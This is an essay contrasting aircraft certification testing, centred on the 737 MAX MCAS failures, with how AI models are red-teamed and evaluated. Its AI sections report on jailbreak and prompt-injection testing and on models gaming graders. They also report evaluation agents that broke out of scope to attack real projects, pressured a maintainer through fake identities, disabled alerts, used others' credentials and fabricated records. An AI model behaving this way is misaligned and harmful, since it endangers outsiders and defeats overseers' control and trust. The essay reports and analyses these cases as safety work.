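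On all three flights, the stick shaker operated and the airspeed and altitude alerts appeared. The NTSB concluded that none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the FAA had made the same assumptions about the accident crews, and that the recommendations did not analyze those pilots' actions.

The repeated commands made partial corrections dangerous, because the airplane could move further out of trim even if the pilot responded to every command. Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 2 degrees. After five rounds, which could take less than two minutes, the airplane is as far out of trim as it would be after one uncorrected movement.

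### The 4-second pilot

The FAA also asked an outside panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the certification of the 737 MAX flight controls. A former NTSB chairman led its 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces the assumption about pilot response to the time test pilots wait before correcting a fault, usually 1 second to recognize it and 3 to react. In 4 seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer a little over 1 degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

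The panel found no studies to support those times. The 3-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots more closely. FAA studies of private pilots found that some took many seconds or even minutes to recognize and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer times than those in the guidance, even when the pilots expected the event. The guidance requires applicants to justify a recognition time only if it is shorter than 1 second.

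A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, so a delay is added before the recovery to make it more realistic. Manufacturers had used this delay to predict how an airline pilot would respond.

The rule on flying an airplane that is out of trim uses the same 3 seconds. Boeing tested the 737 MAX 0.6 degrees out of trim, which is 3 seconds of movement at the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have been 0.8 degrees. One full MCAS movement would have put the airplane about four times as far out of trim as the test did.

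Pilots who switched off the trim motor had to turn the trim wheel by hand, which takes more force as speed and mistrim increase. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces when the panel used it, so it could not show whether a pilot could turn the wheel.

### Were the boundaries sound?

Defenders of bounded testing could argue, with good reason, that Boeing drew its boundaries correctly but made bad assumptions about pilots. Boeing chose the right hazard, simulated the full stabilizer movement, and repeated the assessment after extending MCAS. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight switched off the trim motor and landed, despite the alerts. The NTSB also focused its criticism on the assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to a failure.

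The reply works for the size of the stabilizer movement but not for the cause. Boeing deliberately tested the pilots' response "regardless of underlying cause", in the NTSB's words, which limited the test by keeping the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts out of the simulator. This choice looked harmless on the assumption that pilots would recognize a turning trim wheel at once, whatever else was happening in the cockpit. The test could not correct that assumption because it left out the conditions most likely to prove it wrong.

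If Boeing had simulated a false sensor reading, the alerts would have gone off too, and it could have seen whether pilots still went straight to the runaway-stabilizer procedure. Test pilots told to expect a bad sensor would probably have coped better than an airline crew just after takeoff, so Boeing might also have needed to test ordinary airline pilots who did not know what was coming. Even the crew that landed safely let MCAS move the stabilizer several times before switching off its motor.

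The way Boeing and the FAA divided the certification work also limited what people examined. Under the rules for modified designs, they concentrated on what had changed and what the changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed from the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. The sensors did affect MCAS, but the process did not cover the effects of unchanged parts on changed ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that it should.

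Nobody flagged MCAS for closer study of how pilots would handle it, so Boeing designed no human-factors tests for it. MCAS was described across several documents, some of which did not mention its extension to low speeds. The FAA initially kept the authority to approve important MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing's own certification staff. That staff numbered about 1,500, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 people. The panel believed that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis and found that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

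Boeing mistakenly classified the failure as "major" because it expected pilots to cope. "Major" failures get less demanding analysis than catastrophic ones, which is one reason nobody had to run a better test that might have corrected the classification.

### What changed, and what has not

The FAA's *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary* (2021), its review of the airplane's return to service, lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands among the issues Boeing had to fix. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The difference was far larger on both accident airplanes. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone. The FAA cleared the airplane to fly again in November 2020, with revised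 procedures and simulator training for pilots.

These changes reduce the need for a quick response, which is more reliable than trying to estimate pilots' response times better, but they apply to only one system on one airplane. Several of the NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA went further. The NTSB asked the agency to make manufacturers of all airliners consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also wanted airliners to have tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted applicants to justify recognition and reaction times separately for each failure.

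In December 2020, Congress required new airliner designs certified after the end of 2022 to have a modern system for presenting alerts. It later exempted the last two 737 MAX versions, the 737-7 and 737-10, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker.

The panel had also urged the FAA to finish updating its system safety rule in line with 2001 advice from an industry and government working group. The 2024 rule completed that update but set no standard time for a pilot to respond. The FAA's 2018 flight test guide, which predates both accidents, contains the 3-second and 1-second waits that the panel questioned. In his slides for an October 2024 talk to a National Academies board, *Challenge of Unfailing Safety* (2024), Bruce DeCleene, the FAA's director of senior technical experts for aircraft certification,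 wrote that growing complexity "impedes human interventions".

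## How AI models are searched for failures

Engineers who simulate a broken sensor choose the fault and watch what the airplane does. AI testers usually start with something a model should not do, such as help with a cyberattack, and look for requests or situations that lead the model to do it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in detail how one company searches a model for failures. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. When this one came out in September 2026, Astra was the most capable model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broadly released. The card is OpenAI's own account, but it includes outside testers' findings, including some unfavorable ones. Many of the outside findings come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, some of them before release.

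### Naming the harm

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and ties safeguards to each level. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

The company also writes scenarios, including three for cyberattacks: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial systems that does billions of dollars of damage. Since Astra, it also considers attacks that the model starts by itself, without a malicious user.

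OpenAI therefore defines the harms before testing begins, but only loosely. The definition of Critical gives no number for "many" systems, and testers must judge what counts as hardened.

### Access

Before testing starts, the developer decides which version of the model testers get, which safeguards are switched on, what testers can see and how long they have.

The version of the model that testers use, and how much they can see of its workings, depend on the question. Testers may need a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses, to find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had a helpful-only version of Astra as well as versions with the safeguards working. Four private red-teaming companies tested whether the safeguards hold by attacking the protected model through an interface that showed which layer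 had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own red-teamers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

Testers who can see why an attack failed can improve it faster than a real attacker could. If they still find no failures, that is better evidence that the model resists attacks than if people using the public product find none.

Time is often the tightest limit on these searches. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and had fast access with the model's reasoning visible on only two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the window was short and the model often wrote that it was being tested.

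### Drawing out what the model can do

Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out the most a model can do, or the worst it will do. They try different instructions, give the model tools, and let it work for longer. OpenAI treats its capability scores as lower bounds because more elicitation might have raised them.

In one of OpenAI's tests, experts asked the model Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. OpenAI set the goal, target and tools, and Astra chose where to look. The experts could step in for safety but not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have ended without one. The build it attacked turned out to lack some of the released browser's protections. The experts then asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours.

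AISI reports that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes both its measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

Refusals complicate the scores further. A model that declines to answer a question about viruses may still know the answer, so OpenAI reports a second score that counts refusals as correct. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16, for an adjusted score of 54. OpenAI's warning level is 48, so Astra exceeds it only when refusals count as correct.

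### Searching by hand and by machine

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of them, that gets a model to give help its developer has tried to block. The most rigid way to look for jailbreaks is to replay a fixed list of known ones. OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that worked on earlier models, then ran the same prompts on Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts about cyberattacks, compared with 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%.

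The comparison favors Astra because the attackers designed the prompts to beat older models. OpenAI partly guarded against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, so Astra could not simply have learned that attacker's style.

An adaptive attacker reads each answer and changes its approach. Testers fix the number of attempts, *n*, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. If each attempt works with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

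$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools, used a related measure for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. It estimated that attackers would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% figure applies only to 15 attempts. By the formula, it implies a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt, which would give a 45% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true chance is probably lower, since an attack that has failed 15 times on one scenario may never work there.

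The search for new kinds of jailbreak is the least fixed part. OpenAI chooses the harms and the safeguards under test, and the testers or their software choose the attacks. This search found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

### Grading

A grader, often another AI model, then decides what counts as a failure. For jailbreaks, OpenAI first assesses how much forbidden help the attack unlocks. If it unlocks some, graders measure how much worse the model performs under the attack, since a jailbreak that gets only poor answers is less dangerous. For cyberattacks, they measure this drop with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

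None of the four private companies found a jailbreak that met these criteria, but OpenAI's own testers, who had more access, found jailbreaks that helped with exploits. A reader who saw only the first result would think the safeguards were stronger than the evidence shows.

Grading also goes wrong when a model finds a way to score that the testers did not intend:

- On ExploitBench, Astra got a perfect score, which OpenAI thinks may be inflated. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that.
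- In a protein-binding test, the model had to pick from five candidates without knowing how many of them worked. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because the label of a setting in the test software included the phrase "single_true".
- AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Testers can catch such cases only by reading the records of what the model did, because the score alone looks like success.

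### Repair, retest and report

OpenAI asks outside testers for the full record of each successful attack so that engineers can reproduce it. The engineers then change the model or its safeguards and run the attack again. Before release, OpenAI reran its collection of historical jailbreaks and found no material regressions. It also tried systematic variations on known attacks, none of which produced a working exploit on the benchmark.

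Rerunning an attack tests only whether the engineers have fixed that particular weakness. Variations on the attack test whether the fix also stops similar attacks, and only a new search tests for other weaknesses. OpenAI accepts that some jailbreaks of this kind probably exist for any model like Astra. It aims to make them slow and costly to find, and testing continues after release.

The public card is a summary. A longer internal report contains details that could help attackers. An internal advisory group used that report to make a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI therefore conducted most of the search and also judged the result. It has since revised the card several times, and on September 9 it added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

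### Fixed questions and thresholds

Some pre-release tests look more like examinations than searches. Testers set the questions, the scoring method and a threshold in advance, then score the model's answers. OpenAI uses four such tests to judge whether a model has reached the company's High level, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
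|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The 80% threshold comes from the answers most experts gave. Each of the other three thresholds is roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80% of those tested. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

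A score above the threshold requires OpenAI to apply the safeguards for that level, but it does not stop the release. The thresholds are also "indicative", so OpenAI can weigh them against other evidence. OpenAI has four newer tests for Critical biological capability and acknowledges that setting thresholds for three of them was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four thresholds.

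The Critical level for cyberattacks has no pass mark. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it after its own experts saw the model break into a browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The case for Critical would have looked weaker on Irregular's results alone, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of the evidence.

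### Networks with a goal but no set route

AISI's cyber tests are fixed in some respects and open in others. They include a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in spring 2026, had an average pass rate of 71.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

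AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step break-in at a company. The goal is fixed and the builders know a route to it, but the model has to find one itself. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and a model that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time.

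AISI's next large range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with strong defenses that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review. AISI did not plant a route in it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in.

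In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had done so. They started without login details and had to gain administrator control of the research network. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
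|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the success rate in these conditions is above about 78%. The conditions favored the attacker, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security staff were watching the network. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. AISI plans to correct this mistake and to test starting points both inside and outside the network.

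Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the security center's Peter Haigh, who cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Zero Energy is a bounded failure search by the definition used for airliners, because AISI named the failure and the criterion in advance. But the builders did not know whether there was a way in, and the result surprised them.

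### Deciding when to stop

Fixed tests stop when the questions or runs are used up. More runs give a more precise answer, and AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Stopping early can save a lot of money. For one model on one range, measuring a success rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs, which cost roughly $16,000 at $168 each. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 384 runs, or roughly $65,000.

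Testers can use a rule like this to decide when they have measured a known failure well enough, but not when they have looked long enough for unknown ones, because their results are little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried. In practice, the open searches end because of other limits. Apollo's search ended when its three days of access ran out. AISI said that limited testing time had also restricted its analysis of whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning.

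OpenAI gives no rule for when its own jailbreak search had gone on long enough before release. It publishes only a partial figure for effort. One measured portion of the automated red-teaming used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip, or about 1,000 chips running for a little over eight days. This counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attackers. OpenAI's description of the four private companies' work gives neither hours nor numbers of attempts, so readers can't tell how much searching is behind the statement that they found nothing serious.

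GPU-hour totals are also hard to compare between models. OpenAI says its automated attackers have become more efficient, so the same number of hours produces a harder test than it did a year earlier.

A more telling measure is how long AISI's experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) says this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The time depends on both the strength of the safeguards and the skill of the testers, and the experts eventually got past every system they tested.

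### Tests that reached outsiders

In 2026 several cyber evaluations harmed or targeted people who had no part in them.

The first incident to become public was at OpenAI. In July, Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cyber evaluations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). According to OpenAI, they had been working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

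Later that month Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cyber evaluations. Its later review covers four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

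To look for other cases, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding the known cases is a useful check on the method, although the reviewer was a model from the same family.

The third case was at AISI, which has published the most detail. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation that compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

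The team found that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's human maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used those messages.

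AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Its figures give this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI found no evidence of real harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* stresses that the agents never broke out of AISI's isolated test machines. They did not need to, because the machines already had an open route out. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing body disclosed similar cases on the same day, August 4.

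The software developer Simon Willison was surprised mainly that AISI had placed no restrictions on network access. With the filters off as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets. AISI concedes that its design partly enabled the behavior, but says it did not expect anything so severe. The set-up made the attacks possible, as Willison says, but it does not fully explain them, since agents in the other 112 runs also had open internet access and did nothing similar.

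The task probably contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go outside the intended scope to solve the challenge. In others, the agent had the correct instructions and still went outside the scope. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI says it had not told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before.

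### What the testers paused and changed

AISI stopped all related evaluations, cut off internal access to the most capable models and shut down every run within about an hour of the alert. It then announced lasting changes:

- Evaluators now have to justify internet access for each test, where before it was the default on these ranges.
- Software will watch each evaluation while it runs and flag or block actions outside its scope. In July, general security monitoring had raised the alarm only after the agent had acted.
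- Staff will check that each task has a correct prompt and that a model can solve it by the intended route.

It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AISI published an update on its security changes on October 1 and a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did on October 23. It disabled internet access for all the Zero Energy runs.

OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for training and evaluation, and monitoring that pages staff who can stop a run. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new safeguards until the work met them. It also tests Astra on a version of ExploitGym that stays offline.

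These changes mostly limit what an agent can reach, and they did not end the incidents at once. In late September, Help Net Security reported that Australia's prime minister had confirmed that an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal, where it opened non-public files.

### Turning an incident into a test

After the incidents, both organizations built tests for the same behavior. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second target nearby that was outside the assigned task but easier to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second target in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI notes that the test covers only two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

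AISI's test was less reassuring. It gave a model a hard cyber challenge in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the network, so the model could not reach any real systems, and AISI had again switched off the cyber filters. AISI counted a run as a failure if the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software other people rely on. This happened in 29.2% of Astra's runs, 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of GPT-5.5's.

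OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks earlier, gives a lower figure for Astra's malicious behavior in AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs (12%). The gap probably reflects a difference in set-up or scoring, and is a reason not to treat either figure as the model's general rate of misbehavior.

The same pages of the card show how much the wording of the instructions matters. When AISI changed them to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number of attacks fell from 60 to 2 of 500. Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, which never asked for permission before acting, Astra often did, though it sometimes went ahead after only an automatic reply.

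AISI could not tell how much Astra's behavior depended on noticing that the network was simulated. It designed this test after agents had already attacked real projects. AISI cautions that past incidents are a good source of tests, but testers also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and it calls finding them "an urgent and open technical question".

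## Where the contrast holds and where it is overdrawn

Airliner makers have also found failures that nobody had listed in advance, such as the One-Eleven's deep stall. But that crew encountered it while testing something else, whereas AI developers pay people to look for such failures. The usual contrast is accurate to that extent, and how much of the rest holds depends on which aviation and AI tests are compared.

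### Five relations to failure

The certification tests bring the airplane to different distances from the failure they concern.

| Relation to failure | Test | What happens | What nobody observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approached | Flutter | The crew tracks the damping and stops at the demonstrated dive speed | Flutter itself, and the margin beyond the dive speed |
| Entered and recovered | Stall | The wing stalls and the pilot lowers the nose | Angles of attack far past the stall |
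| Held at the edge | Minimum control speed | Full rudder and 5 degrees of bank just hold the heading | The loss of control at lower speeds |
| Allowed to do damage | Maximum-energy stop | The brakes may burn and the tires may go flat | How much more energy the brakes could take |
| Injected | System failures | Engineers disable or fake one part and watch the others | Causes and combinations that nobody chose |

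The severity of the failure explains most of these differences. Flutter can break a wing in two seconds, so the crew stops short of it. A stall at 15,000 feet only loses some altitude, so the crew flies into it. If a test ruins the brakes, the maker only has to replace a set of wheels.

AI testers can usually go further than any of these crews. A model that writes an attack on a browser inside a sealed test harms nobody, and the testers can restart it and make it fail again. The closest equivalent in aviation is the dynamometer series in which engineers raise the braking energy by about 5% per stop until the brake fails. The 2026 incidents, in which agents under test reached real organizations, showed that testers have this freedom only while the test stays sealed.

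### Six points of comparison

AI testing needs two columns here, because a fixed set of questions and an open search for jailbreaks have little in common.

| | Airliner tests | Fixed AI tests | Open AI searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the failure? | Regulators, and the maker's own safety assessment | The developer or a testing institute | The developer names a broad harm, and testers find the behavior |
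| What sets the limit? | A rule or a calculation | The number of questions or runs | Time, access and computing budget |
| Does theory predict the result? | Usually, and often closely | Only roughly, from earlier models | No |
| What ends the test? | Reaching the limit, or a stopping rule | The last question or run | The time or money runs out |
| What counts as passing? | A criterion in the rules, sometimes a matter of judgment | A score on one side of a threshold | The developer's judgment of what testers found |
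| What does a surprise trigger? | A halt until engineers can explain it | A closer look at the records | A repair, a retest and sometimes a pause |

### Why the contrast is overdrawn

All five aviation tests provoke a failure or go as close to one as is safe. The tests are meant to demonstrate compliance, but they do it by searching for failure within limits. Describing them only by their purpose makes them sound much tamer than they are.

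Regulators also dictate only part of the aviation list of failures, and the applicant's engineers have to think of the rest. OpenAI likewise writes down the harms it will test for in advance, and it can leave some out. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent that switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's order not to send Slack messages as covering the monitoring notifications. It is hard to imagine anyone listing that as a failure condition before testing.

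Much AI testing is as scripted as any in aviation. In December 2026 OpenAI described three ways of measuring whether its models behave as intended: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and AI auditors that search for failures. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the fixed tests check whether an agent gets around restrictions, misleads users, acts without permission or hides the obstacles that kept it from finishing a task. OpenAI uses these tests, which would be called demonstrations in airliner certification, to compare generations of models and to see whether repairs have worked.

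AI tests can have more exact pass criteria than airliner tests. The flutter rule sets no number for damping, while OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge have thresholds set to the percentage point. These thresholds are less binding, though, because OpenAI sets them itself and can still release a model that exceeds them, whereas an airliner maker has to satisfy an authority that can withhold the certificate. Even so, the outcomes can be similar. A maker whose airplane loses damping too quickly may lower the dive speed and sell an airplane with a smaller flight envelope, and a developer may release a model with its riskiest abilities blocked.

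Both fields also respond to surprises in similar ways. OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behavior that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Boeing likewise stopped to correct its wind-tunnel model when the B-52's damping fell unexpectedly. But Boeing needed to know why its prediction was wrong before it resumed work, while an AI developer can resume after training a behavior away and writing a test for it, without learning what caused it.

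Certification tests and AI red-teaming both find failures without showing how often they will happen in service. OpenAI's auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. RBC-Ukraine reports that such findings depend on the auditors' access and resources and give no rate for ordinary use. A stall test likewise doesn't measure how often airline pilots stall. But the airliner's maker also has a safety assessment that estimates how often equipment will fail, and an AI developer has nothing comparable.

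### What theory gives the test pilot

The two fields differ much more in the theory they can rely on. Engineers can use damping readings at 400 knots to help calculate damping at 460 because the same equations cover both speeds. No comparable theory predicts a model's answer to the next prompt from its answers to the previous thousand. AISI's experts wrongly expected their hardest simulated network to keep out every model released in 2026.

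Engineers can also use theory to decide which tests to skip. An airliner has an enormous number of combinations of weight, balance, flap setting, altitude and power. Engineers test relatively few of them because they know which are worst: a forward center of gravity for stall speed, an aft one for stall recovery, a light airplane for minimum control speed. An AI test with only 20 features that testers can switch on or off, such as internet access or a deadline in the instructions, has more than a million combinations. At $429 each, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run on that network, trying every combination once would cost about $450 million. Testers therefore have to sample, without a theory for identifying the worst combinations.

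Speed is also a convenient variable because crews can change it in small steps as they approach danger. Flight testers start in the "heart of the envelope", where they trust the design most, and work outward. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor recommends this habit to AI developers. He concedes that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions, that it may change as the system learns, and that the same input can produce different outputs. He does not know whether this difficulty is inherent in AI, comes from a lack of instruments, or will shrink once AI testers have decades of practice.

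Part of the contrast may shrink, because red-teamers can raise the number of attempts, the hours and the computing budget in steps. An aircraft's response to speed is also not always as smooth as a test card implies, as the NASA test wing's late loss of damping showed. But 380 knots is certainly between 360 and 400, whereas nobody can say which of two prompts is closer to causing a failure. In AISI's test, a more explicit instruction to stay off the internet was enough to stop nearly all of Astra's attacks.

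An airplane in a flutter test also faces no attacker. A limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours makes sense because valves stick and pipes burst by chance. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Prompts typed at random would succeed about once in a million tries, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it every time and post it online, so the one-in-a-million figure is almost useless for estimating the risk.

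### When the airplane has an opponent

Aviation regulators do have to deal with opponents in one field, cybersecurity. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (Blecken, Hintze and God, 2024) reports that EASA's specification CS 25.1319 made cybersecurity a mandatory part of certification in 2020. The specification covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", or hacking. It does not cover physical damage to the equipment, as the security testing company Pen Test Partners points out.

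The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) explains how makers comply. EASA accepts two industry standards, one on process and one on methods. They define security assurance levels, which give more scrutiny to systems whose corruption would be more dangerous. In early 2024 the FAA was still applying matching special conditions to individual designs, and the association expected formal US rules that year.

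The methods standard, DO-356A in the United States and ED-203A in Europe, calls for an activity named refutation. Butcher (2021), in *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives*, contrasts it with ordinary verification. Testers doing verification check that a security requirement holds, while refuters try to prove that it doesn't and look for behavior that no requirement mentions. The standard says to keep the two activities separate because refuters have to work "from an attacker perspective".

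The refuters have several tools:

- In penetration testing, they try to break in.
- In fuzzing, software feeds the system large numbers of altered inputs and watches for odd behavior. Butcher values this partly because people who know a design tend to rule out the inputs that would break it.
- They also analyze the code, and sometimes prove mathematically that it cannot fail in a particular way.

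Pen Test Partners' *Aviation Cyber Security* advises assuming that the system is insecure unless proven otherwise, and giving the testers source code, documentation and access to the designers. OpenAI's own red-teamers had a similar advantage with Astra.

Under the standard, the refuters must look for new vulnerabilities and find out whether an attacker could exploit them. They must follow a written plan, which the authority normally has to approve. The maker then has to fix each vulnerability, protect it with a security measure, deal with it elsewhere in the aircraft, or justify accepting the risk. It records any vulnerabilities it leaves in place in a vulnerability dossier.

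The standard gives no guidance on how much refutation is enough, and Butcher shows why the usual measures don't answer that question. Software engineers judge how thorough a set of tests is by coverage, the share of the code's decisions that the tests exercise. In his example, a set of tests achieves full coverage on a demanding measure and finds no bugs. When the engineers rerun the same tests and let the software keep its memory from one test to the next, coverage is still 100%, but the tests reveal a serious fault.

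Refutation, though part of airliner certification, is therefore an open-ended search for failures, or close to one, because neither the weaknesses nor the right stopping point is fully known beforehand. Its practitioners, like AI red-teamers, have trouble saying when they have done enough. This suggests that the contrast depends more on whether a hazard involves an opponent than on whether the field is aviation or AI.

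Aviation testers still differ from AI red-teamers. They agree on a plan with the certification authority before trying to make a system fail, and the software they attack is usually far more predictable than a language model. They also have less freedom to experiment on the finished product. The Aerospace Industries Association (2021) shares official concerns that security tests on airplanes already in operation could have severe consequences.

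The aviation standards would not be enough for an airplane that used AI, either. The association's 2024 paper says they may help secure the AI software on board but don't protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. They also don't cover attacks that keep a system from using its model.

### Tests that the model can recognize

A wing flutters at the same speed whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may be able to tell when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

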